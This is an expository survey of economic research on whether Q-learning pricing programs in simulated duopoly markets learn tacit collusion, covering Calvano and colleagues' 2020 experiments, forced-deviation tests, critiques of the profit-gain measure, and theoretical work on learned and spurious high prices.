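# How robust is the finding that reinforcement learners spontaneously learn to collude?

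## Background: competition, collusion and how a pricing program learns

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software produces cartel-like prices without being instructed to. Firms increasingly let programs set their prices, and some of these programs use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. They try a price, record the profit and come to favour prices that have earned high profits. In simulated markets, such programs often end up charging far more than the competitive price, although they cannot communicate with each other. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), and economists have disputed its meaning ever since. Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing whether prices are high from whether a strategy of punishing price cuts keeps them high.

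Both questions need a benchmark. When two sellers of similar products set their prices simultaneously in repeated rounds, the competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither gains by changing its own price in a single round, given the other's price. It can lie well above cost, because buyers who prefer one product will pay a little more for it. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, as a single owner of both firms would want. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

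### Two sellers, two prices

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, shrink the market of the 2020 study to a size at which pencil and paper suffice. Each seller can charge only the competitive price, 1.473, or the monopoly price, 1.925. A unit costs 1 to make. The quantity that seller 1 sells depends on both prices:

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

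The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. Profit is the quantity sold times the margin, p₁ − 1. When both sellers charge 1.925, each sells 0.365 units at a margin of 0.925 and earns 0.3375. When both charge 1.473, each sells more (0.471 units) at about half the margin and earns 0.2229. If one charges 1.473 while the other charges 1.925, the cheaper seller sells 0.778 units and its rival sells 0.128. The table gives the per-round profit of the seller whose price is on the left.

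| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.925** | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| **Seller charges 1.473** | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by pricing low whatever the rival does. If the rival prices high, the seller earns 0.3679 by pricing low and 0.3375 by pricing high. If the rival prices low, the figures are 0.2229 and 0.1180. So both sellers price low, even though each would earn 51 percent more if both priced high. This structure is called the prisoner's dilemma.

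Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each seller follows a simple rule: charge 1.925 as long as both sellers have always done so, and after any departure charge 1.473 for ever. This rule is known as grim trigger. A seller that undercuts now gains 0.0304 once and then loses 0.1146 in every later round. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight that next period's profit gets relative to this period's. (An interest rate of 5 percent per round corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95.) Profit two rounds away gets the weight δ², and so on, so that a steady profit of 1 per round is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the price high pays if

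0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.3679 + 0.2229 × δ/(1 − δ)

and, solved for the discount factor, if

δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3679 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.21.

At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 6.75, while cutting it is worth only 4.60. At a discount factor of 0.1, cutting the price is worth slightly more than keeping it high, 0.393 compared with 0.375.

The threshold of 0.21 is specific to this small example. A milder punishment, with one round of low prices and then a return to high ones, raises it to about 0.27. Letting sellers choose any price raises it more. The most profitable cut against a rival charging 1.925 is then only to about 1.66 and earns roughly 0.41, and Calvano and colleagues accordingly put the grim-trigger threshold in their full market at about 0.40. When products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer, the threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 1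 − 1/n for n sellers, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues show in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission. High prices are therefore harder to sustain with more sellers.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication, because each expects a price cut to be punished. Ivaldi and colleagues give two conditions for this expectation to deter price cuts. The punishment must cost the undercutter more than the cut brings in, and punishing must be in the sellers' own interest once the cut has happened. Grim trigger easily meets the second condition, since the best reply to a rival who will charge 1.473 forever is to charge 1.473 too.

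The theory is much weaker at predicting what sellers will actually do. Two sellers who always charge the low price are also in equilibrium, at every discount factor, so a proof that collusion is possible doesn't show that people or programs will arrive at it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economics offers little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach.

### Why high prices alone are not enough

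Most economists in this debate call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them. Calvano and colleagues defend this restriction on practical grounds. Sellers may also charge too much because they have overlooked a profitable price cut, but a firm would probably soon discard a program that made such mistakes on a large scale. When a credible threat sustains the prices, the firm has nothing to gain by switching to a better program while its rival keeps the old one. This is a good reason to care about the mechanism, but it does less to settle how much harm is at stake. Customers pay the same price in both cases, and a firm can hardly notice an overlooked price cut unless somebody tries it.

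The term "algorithmic collusion" is also used more loosely than the definition suggests. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) list at least three phenomena that go by that name: learned punishment, high prices set by programs that cannot remember what a rival did, and high prices set by sellers who estimate demand as if they had no rivals.

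A punishment scheme also doesn't have to look like a response to cheating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) takes its criterion from the game theory of the 1970s and 1980s. Under that criterion, the scheme prescribes a path of prices and responds to departures from it in a way that makes departing unprofitable. Grim trigger, read literally, also punishes a seller for raising its price. A program that reacts the same way to every unexpected price could therefore still be colluding, which makes tests of learned strategies harder to interpret.

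### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profit for each action in each situation and updates one entry at a time. An action is a price, and the situation is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. The table for the two-price market has four situations and eight entries, while the 2020 study has fifteen prices, 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Including last period's prices makes punishment possible, because the table can then hold a rule such as "go low after a round in which the rival went low." A program without memory has a table with a single row and cannot respond to a price cut, because it has no record of one.

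Each round runs the same way. The program looks up the row for the current situation and, unless it is exploring, charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit π and the new situation s′, and it revises the entry for the price p that it has just charged in the old situation s:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest entry in row s′]

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the price's value. It adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of the best continuation, according to the table's current entries. The learning rate α is the weight this new estimate gets relative to the old one. At a learning rate of 0.15, an entry's initial value still has a weight of nearly 4 percent after twenty updates. A very high rate makes the program overwrite earlier estimates too quickly.

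A single update shows how slowly this goes. Calvano and colleagues start every entry at the profit that the price would bring for ever against a rival who picks prices at random. With two prices and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one, in all four situations. Now suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last round and both happen to do so again. The program earns 0.3375 and lands in the same situation, where the highest entry is 5.908. The entry for the high price becomes

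0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) ≈ 4.764.

The other seven entries don't change, and the low price still has the highest value. The program would choose the low price in the next round unless it were exploring.

It would also never find out whether its low estimate of the high price was right, so programmers build in exploration. The exploration rate, ε, is the probability that the program tries a random price instead of the one with the highest entry. In the standard set-up it starts at 1 and falls according to ε = exp(−βt), where t counts the rounds and β sets the speed. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, a value that the 2020 study uses for its closer analysis, the probability of a random pick is still 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million. Early play is therefore close to random, and researchers examine the strategies that remain once exploration has faded.

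Q-learning has been proved to find the best policy for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof no longer holds when the environment contains another learner. For example, a learner's table has an entry for cutting its price to 1.473 after a round of high prices. If the rival charges the high price in that situation, the cut earns 0.3679. Once the rival has learned to charge a low price there, the same cut earns 0.2229 and leads to a different next round. The entry then averages results against earlier versions of the rival. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the single-learner proofs assume that profit and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the learner's own action, an assumption that a changing rival violates. Den Boer and colleagues add that a decline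 in the rival's exploration is enough to change the best strategy, because the best reply to a rival that prices at random half the time differs from the best reply to one that hardly ever does.

Programs that learn side by side often still settle on stable strategies. The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes when they settle, and on what, as an open question. Researchers therefore let the programs run until their strategies stop changing, then check whether each has found a best reply to the other. If not, a high price may just be a mistake that the programs are making together.

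### Two measures of the outcome

To compare results across markets, researchers place them on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. They do so in two ways. The profit gain, written Δ, uses profits:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The price index uses the same formula as the profit gain, with the average, competitive and monopoly prices in place of the corresponding profits. Both measures equal 0 when both sellers charge the competitive price and 1 when both charge the monopoly price, but they can differ widely at other prices. In the market above, an average price of 1.699 is halfway between the two benchmarks, so the price index is 0.50. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports a profit gain of 0.70 when both sellers charge exactly that price. The profit gain is higher than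 the price index because the first steps up from the competitive price add more profit than the last steps towards the monopoly price. If one seller charges 1.925 and the other 1.473, the average price is the same, but average profit is only 0.243 and the profit gain drops to about 0.17.

As prices rise above the monopoly level, the price index keeps rising but the profit gain falls. When two sellers both charge 2.40, they lose so many customers that each earns 0.201, less than under competition. Their profit gain is −0.19 and their price index is 2.05. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), an experiment with language models as sellers, reports both measures because a negative profit gain alone could mean either a price war or prices above the monopoly level.

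Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the profit measure the "collusion index", while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use that name for the price measure, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Small positive values are also hard to interpret, because the fifteen prices in the 2020 study do not include the exact competitive price. Two programs that settle on the nearest price above it already show a profit gain of about 0.12.

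Neither measure shows why prices are high. To separate the possible reasons, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, introduced the terms genuine and spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, reward and punishment keep prices high, so a seller who cuts its price loses more from the response than it gains from the cut. In spurious collusion, prices stay high because the programs failed to find a profitable price cut. Programs without memory can produce only the spurious kind because they cannot punish a cut, and so can programs with a discount factor near zero, because they give almost no weight to future losses. For patient programs with memory, high prices alone don't show which kind of collusion is present. Den Boer and colleagues give the extreme case of two sellers that charge the monopoly price whatever happens. Their profit gain is 1, yet in the two-price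 market either of them could earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 in every round by charging the low price.

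## The simulations that found collusion

Simulated programs restricted competition well before 2020, but the early results did not establish why. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had Q-learning programs choose quantities instead of prices. In such a market, total output determines the price, so producing less raises it. The programs generally produced less than competing firms would, though they usually stopped short of full collusion. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion and stressed that it emerged without any punishment mechanism.

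Economists saw the missing punishment as a problem. Calvano and colleagues point out that the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future, conditions under which only spurious collusion is possible. If punishment had been holding output down, output should have risen when punishment was removed. It fell instead, which suggests that the programs had failed to learn their best strategy. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) had already shown that Q-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium.

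### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues designed their study to tell these explanations apart. Costs and demand are the same as in the two-price example, but each program can choose among fifteen prices, from 1.428 to 1.970 in steps of about 0.039. The lowest is just below the competitive price of 1.473, and the highest is just above the monopoly price of 1.925. Both programs start with no information about demand, store only the previous round's prices, and use a discount factor of 0.95.

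The result could depend on how much the programs explore and how quickly they revise their estimates. Calvano and colleagues therefore combined 100 learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 speeds at which exploration fades. Random exploration takes a program to each table entry between about four times, at the fastest speed, and about 450 times, at the slowest. They ran 1,000 sessions of each of the 10,000 combinations, and counted a session as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions finished, typically after several hundred thousand rounds or more.

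The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues looked more closely at one setting, with a learning rate of 0.15 and fairly extensive exploration. The sessions in that setting ended as follows.

| Where prices settled | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share of these sessions in equilibrium |
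|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64.3% | 0.860 | 67.2% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

The two sellers ended up charging the same price round after round in only 28 percent of sessions, although their programs started out identical.

The last column comes from a check for mistakes, in which Calvano and colleagues held one program's final strategy fixed and calculated what each price would earn the other in the long run. A session counts as an equilibrium if both programs had learned a best reply for every situation that actually arose. In the remaining sessions, the errors were mostly small. Averaged over all sessions, a program gave up 0.2 percent of the long-run profit it could have earned, often because the ideal price lay between two available ones.

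The equilibrium sessions had an average profit gain of 0.854, practically the same as the rest, so the high prices do not depend on the programs' errors. The learned strategies must also make price cuts reduce profits in later rounds, since at such high prices a well-chosen cut would otherwise be profitable.

This check covers only the situations that arise in normal play. The programs very rarely had best replies in all other situations too, such as after an unexpected price. Their threats therefore fall short of Ivaldi and colleagues' requirement that punishing be in the sellers' own interest, but the average loss across all situations was only under 2 percent.

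### Forcing a price cut

The best-known part of the study is a forced-deviation test. Calvano and colleagues let each pair of trained programs settle, then made one program cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. From the next round on, both programs followed their learned strategies again, and the researchers recorded how they responded.

On average, the rival responded to a price cut by lowering its own price, and prices then rose back, usually within five to seven rounds. The most common shared price was 1.78, at which each seller earns 0.322 per round. A cut to 1.58 raises the deviating seller's profit to 0.353, a gain of 0.031. In the following round, the rival drops its price to about 1.54. If the deviating seller then charges about the same, each earns 0.252, so the deviating seller loses 0.070 in that round alone, more than twice its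 gain from the cut. Calvano and colleagues put the net loss at 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

The punishment was milder than grim trigger, which the programs never learned. Prices stayed above the competitive level even at the bottom of the price war. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration during training. While both programs still explore, one will sooner or later undercut the other by accident. An unforgiving strategy would then trap both at low prices, so only strategies that recover from such accidents can keep prices high.

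Two details persuaded them that the programs were punishing price cuts rather than mechanically returning to the old prices. After a small forced cut, both programs set prices even lower before raising them again, which a mechanical return would not be expected to produce. Harsher reactions were also associated with higher profit gains across the learning settings (correlation 0.76).

Other details are weaker evidence of collusion. The rival's reaction hardly depended on the size of the cut, and in 92 percent of sessions the programs returned to the old prices from all 225 possible situations, including those in which both had changed their price. Later researchers dispute whether such a pattern is a learned punishment.

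### Programs that cannot collude

Another way to test the explanation is to take away the programs' ability to collude and see whether the high prices disappear. They persisted in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations but mostly disappeared in the 2020 market. Calvano and colleagues found that programs without memory earned only slightly more than the spacing of the price list alone would produce. When programs had memory but were less patient, the profit gain shrank steadily as the discount factor fell, reaching 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Below that, the gain rose slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the learning rule, since a lower discount factor also gives new profits more weight relative to old estimates.

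Both comparisons also change the learning process. A program without memory has 15 table entries instead of 3,375, so under the same exploration schedule it tries each one 225 times as often. It may price competitively partly because it has learned more thoroughly. Lowering the discount factor doesn't change the table's size, but it does change the effective speed of learning. Since the two checks have different weaknesses and give similar results, it is hard to attribute the whole effect to poor learning.

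### Less favourable markets

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time and left the learning settings alone.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers, steady demand | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
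| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |

Theory predicts the decline with more sellers, but part of it occurs because the learning problem gets harder. A third seller expands each program's table to around 50,000 entries and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs explore more and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain rose to about 0.75. Forced price cuts still set off price wars, which tended to be longer and harsher than with two sellers.

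Unequal costs are supposed to hinder collusion because the sellers have to settle how to divide the profit as well as what prices to charge. The programs managed both surprisingly well, and the high-cost seller received a disproportionate share of the gain. Joint profit would have been higher if the low-cost seller had sold more, but it would then have had to compensate its rival, and the programs cannot pay each other. This explains at least part of the lower profit gain.

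Random demand also reduced collusion only to a limited extent, although the shocks were independent from round to round and the programs could not observe them before setting a price. Greater similarity between the products has opposing effects on collusion, because a price cut attracts more customers but a price war also hurts profits more.

The most disruptive change was to have an additional seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions then ended in equilibrium, and the punishments became so mild that cutting prices was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Profits still remained far above the competitive level. The evidence for high prices in this market is therefore considerably better than the evidence that punishment sustains them.

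Each change was tested alone, so the table does not show how the programs would cope with several at once, as they would have to in most real markets. Calvano and colleagues also left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. With such changes, a rival could not tell whether a firm had cut its price because its costs had fallen or because it had started to undercut. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later computational experiment, studies fluctuating costs.

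### Sellers who take turns

In the 2020 market both sellers set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers that unlikely for real software and has the sellers take turns instead. Each price stays in force for two rounds, and the program whose turn it is chooses a price based only on its rival's current one. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. There are seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, so each table has 49 entries. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125 per round. A seller that undercuts with a price of 1/3 earns 0.222 until its rival responds.

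Klein also uses a different competitive benchmark, a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. When sellers take turns and care about the future, constant pricing at or just above cost is no longer the natural competitive outcome. The cycle yields a profit of about 0.061 per round.

In 667 of 1,000 runs the programs reached an equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and in 241 of those they charged the monopoly price. Klein ran the forced-deviation test on these 241 runs. After the cut, prices fell further and the deviating program lost more than it had gained, but prices were back at the monopoly level after a few rounds. The price jumped straight back up in each run, but at different times, so the average recovery looks gradual, as it does in the 2020 study.

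With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in equilibrium. The programs mostly fell into cycles of slow undercutting and sudden price increases. One program always bore the cost of raising the price, and the other profited from it. Average profits still exceeded the benchmark, so here too, prices stayed high without the equilibrium strategies that were supposed to explain them.

Averages also hide how differently identical programs can end up. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, ran Klein's seven-price market another 1,000 times and grouped the runs by their final prices. In 25 percent of runs, prices settled at the monopoly level. They settled at 1/3 in 42 percent and at 2/3 in 3 percent, and kept cycling in the other 30 percent. The average profit across all runs was 0.109. The grouping uses only prices, so it does not identify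 the runs in which a threat of punishment keeps the price up.

Siegieda also gave the two sellers unequal memories. When one seller could take into account its own last price as well as its rival's, 51 percent of runs reached the monopoly price. When one had no memory, 74 percent of runs settled at a price of 1/6, where each seller earns 0.069, barely more than the benchmark. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion, and it does reduce or eliminate the cycling. But the second case is a poor example of collusion, because the paper's figures imply an average price of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 when both sellers have equal memory.

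### Sellers who see only the market price

In the simulations described so far, every program could see what its rival had charged. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) removed that information in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*. Their programs choose quantities, as in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations. Each of two firms would produce 100 units under competition and 75 under full collusion. Demand is randomly high or low in each round, and the programs set their output based only on the last market price. A low price may mean that the rival produced more or that demand was weak.

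The profit gain was 0.76, compared with 0.84 in the same market with steady demand and visible outputs. It was still 0.72 with much larger demand shocks, 0.73 with three firms and 0.67 with four. Poor visibility reduced the profit gain by somewhat more than the first comparison suggests. When demand was steady, programs that used only the price had a higher profit gain (0.90) than programs that used both outputs, possibly because their tables were much smaller. After allowing for this and for the effect of random demand itself, Calzolari and colleagues attribute a loss of about 9 percentage points to imperfect monitoring.

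The learned strategies varied a good deal between sessions, but on average the programs clearly produced more after a low price, whatever caused it. Price wars therefore broke out after weak demand as well as after a deviation. In economic theory, collusion requires this, because if low prices went unpunished whenever weak demand might have caused them, a firm could expand its output without being punished.

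The programs remembered only one round, so they could not count how long a price war had lasted. Price wars ended because each round of punishment was milder than the one before. The extra output was small enough for the price to recover slightly, and the programs responded to the higher price with less extra output. In the market with larger shocks, the average strategy hardly reacted to ordinary price changes and triggered punishment only when prices were low.

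### What the profit gain measures

Most of these results are reported as a profit gain, and den Boer and colleagues object that this number measures neither collusion nor extra profit. It depends partly on the list of available prices. The spacing of the fifteen prices in the 2020 market can by itself account for a profit gain of 0.12, and thirteen of them are above the competitive level. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers who pick from this list at random charge 1.699 on average and earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition. Sellers who have learned nothing would therefore show a profit gain of about 0.50.

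The same tilt affects early learning. A rival who picks prices at random usually charges more than 1.473, and the best reply to such a rival is about 1.58. The starting entries are calculated for such a rival, so both programs initially rate 1.58 highest in every situation. If they kept charging that price, their profit gain would be about 0.38.

This part of the objection does not undermine the headline result. A profit gain of 0.85 is well above what random pricing produces. Programs without memory ended up only slightly above 0.12 with the same list of prices, so the list alone cannot keep profits high once exploration has faded. The middling values, 0.56 for four sellers and less than 0.60 with entry and exit, are harder to interpret because each would need a comparison with random pricing in the same market.

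The other difficulty is that the profit gain counts only what the sellers earn after their strategies have settled, whereas the programs are supposed to maximise discounted profit from the first round. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after round 165 contributes less than 0.1 percent of the total. During those 165 rounds the programs choose prices almost entirely at random, so any extra profit comes from the price list being centred above the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 0.172 per round, less than competitive pricing earns.

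This matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to adopt such a program, but less to customers, who pay the high prices once the strategies have settled. A discount factor closer to 1 would give later rounds more weight, but would also make learning harder. Den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain falls as the discount factor approaches 1, and falls much further when the list of prices is centred on the competitive level.

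## What mathematical analysis shows about learning and high prices

A simulation shows the prices that programs reached under one set of conditions, and a proof can establish whether they had to reach those prices, but only if the learning process is simple enough to analyse. The available proofs therefore rest on assumptions that the simulated programs often violate, and the results differ considerably depending on the assumptions.

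### Which strategies can last

In the two-price market, a strategy sets a price for each of the four possible combinations of last round's prices. This gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs, so den Boer and colleagues could check them all. They held the exploration rate fixed and looked for pairs in which each strategy is the best reply to the other, given that the rival sometimes picks a price at random. Only three pairs qualify, and in each of them both sellers use the same strategy. The three strategies are always charging the low price, grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise.

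Under win-stay-lose-shift, a price cut leads to one round of low prices from both sellers. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price. This mild punishment works at discount factors above about 0.27.

Always charging the low price is an equilibrium at any exploration rate. The two punishing strategies are equilibria only if the rival's behaviour is reasonably predictable, because a rival who mostly picks prices at random will neither reward a high price nor punish a low one. Den Boer and colleagues calculated the exploration rates at which each becomes an equilibrium for a discount factor of 0.95, then ran 1,000 simulations to see which strategies the programs ended up playing.

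| Strategy of both sellers | Equilibrium if exploration rate is below | Available from round | Share of runs ending there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | any rate | start | 3.6% |
| Grim trigger | 0.515 | 6,633 | 2.4% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.292 | 12,308 | 41% |
| Any other pair | never | never | about 53% |

These numbers of rounds depend on how fast exploration fades. Den Boer and colleagues set β to 10⁻⁴, since two prices require less exploration than fifteen. With the 2020 study's value of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the exploration rate would cross the same two thresholds after about 166,000 and 308,000 rounds.

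The simulations matched this timing. Hardly any pairs played win-stay-lose-shift before round 12,308, and the share playing it then rose until about round 40,000. Grim trigger was available much earlier, but few runs reached it because it cannot recover from an accidental low price.

By the end, both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, although only 43 percent of runs had reached one of the two punishing equilibria. Much of the high pricing therefore came from pairs in which at least one program could have improved its strategy. The figure of 53 percent outside equilibrium is less bad than it sounds, because Den Boer and colleagues require a best reply in all four situations, whereas the 2020 study's count of equilibria considered only the situations that arose in play. Some of the 53 percent may be pairs whose mistakes would reduce their profits only if one of them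 departed from the usual prices.

Checking every pair of strategies becomes impractical with more prices, since three prices already allow 387 million pairs. But den Boer and colleagues prove one part of the result for any number of prices. While the exploration rate is close enough to 1, the only equilibrium is to keep charging the best reply to a rival who prices at random, which is a price of 1.58 in the 2020 market. Programs that start by exploring at random therefore always go through a period in which no punishing strategy is an equilibrium.

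### Why separate programs need a coincidence

When win-stay-lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, most pairs of programs are still charging the low price. To adopt this strategy, each program must come to rate the high price above the low one in the situation where both have just charged the high price, and it can learn to do so only by being in that situation. Two programs that both rate the low price higher get there only if both explore in the same round and both pick the high price. The probability of this is ε²/4, which is 2.1 percent in round 12,308 and less than 1 in 10,000 by round 40,000.

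One round in which both programs charge the high price is seldom enough to make them switch to it. In the next round, the high price's entry rises relative to the low price's if both programs charge the high price again, which at first takes another joint accident. The same happens if both charge the low price, because the profit of only 0.2229 reduces the low price's entry. If they charge different prices, the high price's entry falls relative to the low price's for both programs, because the one charging the high price earns only 0.1180 and the one charging the low price earns 0.3679. The two programs must also switch at roughly the same time, because a program that switches alone is undercut by its rival, and the poor results may soon push it back to the low price. As exploration fades, joint accidents become so rare that the pairs still charging the low price hardly ever switch.

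Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, remove the need for coincidence by giving both sellers a single shared table. They prove that Q-learning with a one-round memory can then move from always charging the low price to win-stay-lose-shift. Without exploration, it happens in two steps:

1. Both sellers charge the low price round after round, and its entry sinks towards the value of earning 0.2229 for ever, which is 4.458 at a discount factor of 0.95. If the high price's entry in that situation started above this level, both sellers eventually switch to the high price after a low round.
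2. They now alternate between high and low rounds. The low price's entry after a high round sinks too, towards 5.575. If the high price's entry in that situation started above 5.575, both sellers begin to stay at the high price.

The proof also covers a small amount of exploration. However, it requires optimistic starting entries, and those in the 2020 study are too low. In the two-price market, they give the high price a starting value of 4.555 in every situation, which is enough for the first step but not the second. Without exploration, two such sellers would keep alternating between high and low prices. Programs with separate tables, like those in the 2020 study, are also not guaranteed to switch together. The proof shows that punishing strategies can be learned from scratch, but it applies to programs that are much better coordinated than the simulated ones.

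### High prices without punishment

Some programs charge high prices for long periods even though they have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute this to Q-learning updating only its value estimate for the price it has just charged.

Suppose two memoryless programs both charge the high price. Occasionally one tries the low price at random, earns more, and raises its estimate of what the low price earns. Eventually that estimate overtakes the one for the high price, and the program switches. Its rival does badly and soon switches too. Now both earn little, and because they charge the low price almost every round, their estimates for it fall quickly. Their estimates for the high price hardly change, because they rarely charge it, so those estimates still reflect the good profits from when both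 prices were high. Both programs return to the high price and the cycle begins again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but their estimates go wrong in the same direction at the same time.

They analyse it in a prisoner's dilemma with a parameter g between 1 and 2. Each player earns 2g if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector earns 2 + g and a lone cooperator earns g, so a higher g makes cooperation more attractive, although defecting always pays more in a single round. The critical exploration rate is

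1 − √((2 − g)/g),

which is 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. Above this rate, both programs learn to defect. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting entries. The programs either learn to defect or settle into a mixture in which they cooperate at least half the time.

Banchio and Mantegazza derive this formula by replacing the jumpy learning process with a smooth one, in which updates are infinitely small and frequent. They also assume that both programs start with identical entries and explore at the same rate. For unequal rates, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations instead of a formula.

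Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, confirm that the smooth version fits the simulations at Banchio and Mantegazza's settings but find a poorer fit elsewhere. When they cut the exploration rate from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵, cooperation became less common for values of g up to 1.6, although the theory predicts more of it. A smaller learning rate should make the approximation more accurate, but it made cooperation harder to sustain. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the assumed symmetry. In the smooth version, two programs that start out identical remain identical, whereas real programs diverge, and mutual defection is hard to leave once they reach it. Coupling convincingly explains how memoryless programs can sustain high prices for a time, but its formula predicts poorly when they will.

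Algorithms' price experiments can be correlated, as well as their estimates. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied a bandit algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of each price's profit without modelling the rival. They used Upper Confidence Bound, a version that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried prices and charges the price with the highest total, so it explores without randomness. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, explain the resulting high prices by symmetry. Two identical algorithms of this kind try the same prices at the same times, so neither observes how much it would earn by undercutting the other. This symmetry cannot explain the 2020 results, because those programs explored at random and independently of each other.

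Coupling and correlated experiments both produce spurious collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask whether prices can also be high when the sellers miss no profitable price cut and nobody has programmed a threat. In their model, one seller first commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm, and may even choose among pricing rules that ignore everything the first seller does.

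A simple case shows why prices stay high. Suppose two sellers have no production costs, the cheaper one serves the whole market, and prices range from 0 to 1, the monopoly price. The second seller picks its price uniformly at random from this range in every round. If the first seller charges p, it undercuts the second with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge about 1/2. On average, the first seller then earns 0.25 per round and the second earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas ordinary competition would have driven the price almost to zero.

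Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices reach at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price whenever the second seller earns as much as it would by pricing at random. The fraction they prove is small, but their numerical work suggests that the true fraction is at least 0.74. If the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. This contradicts the view, shared by Calvano and colleagues, that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

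The arrangement may not be free of threats. If the second seller cut its prices permanently, the first would lower its own just by continuing to learn, and the second would lose from this. That response arguably counts as punishment under Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's criterion.

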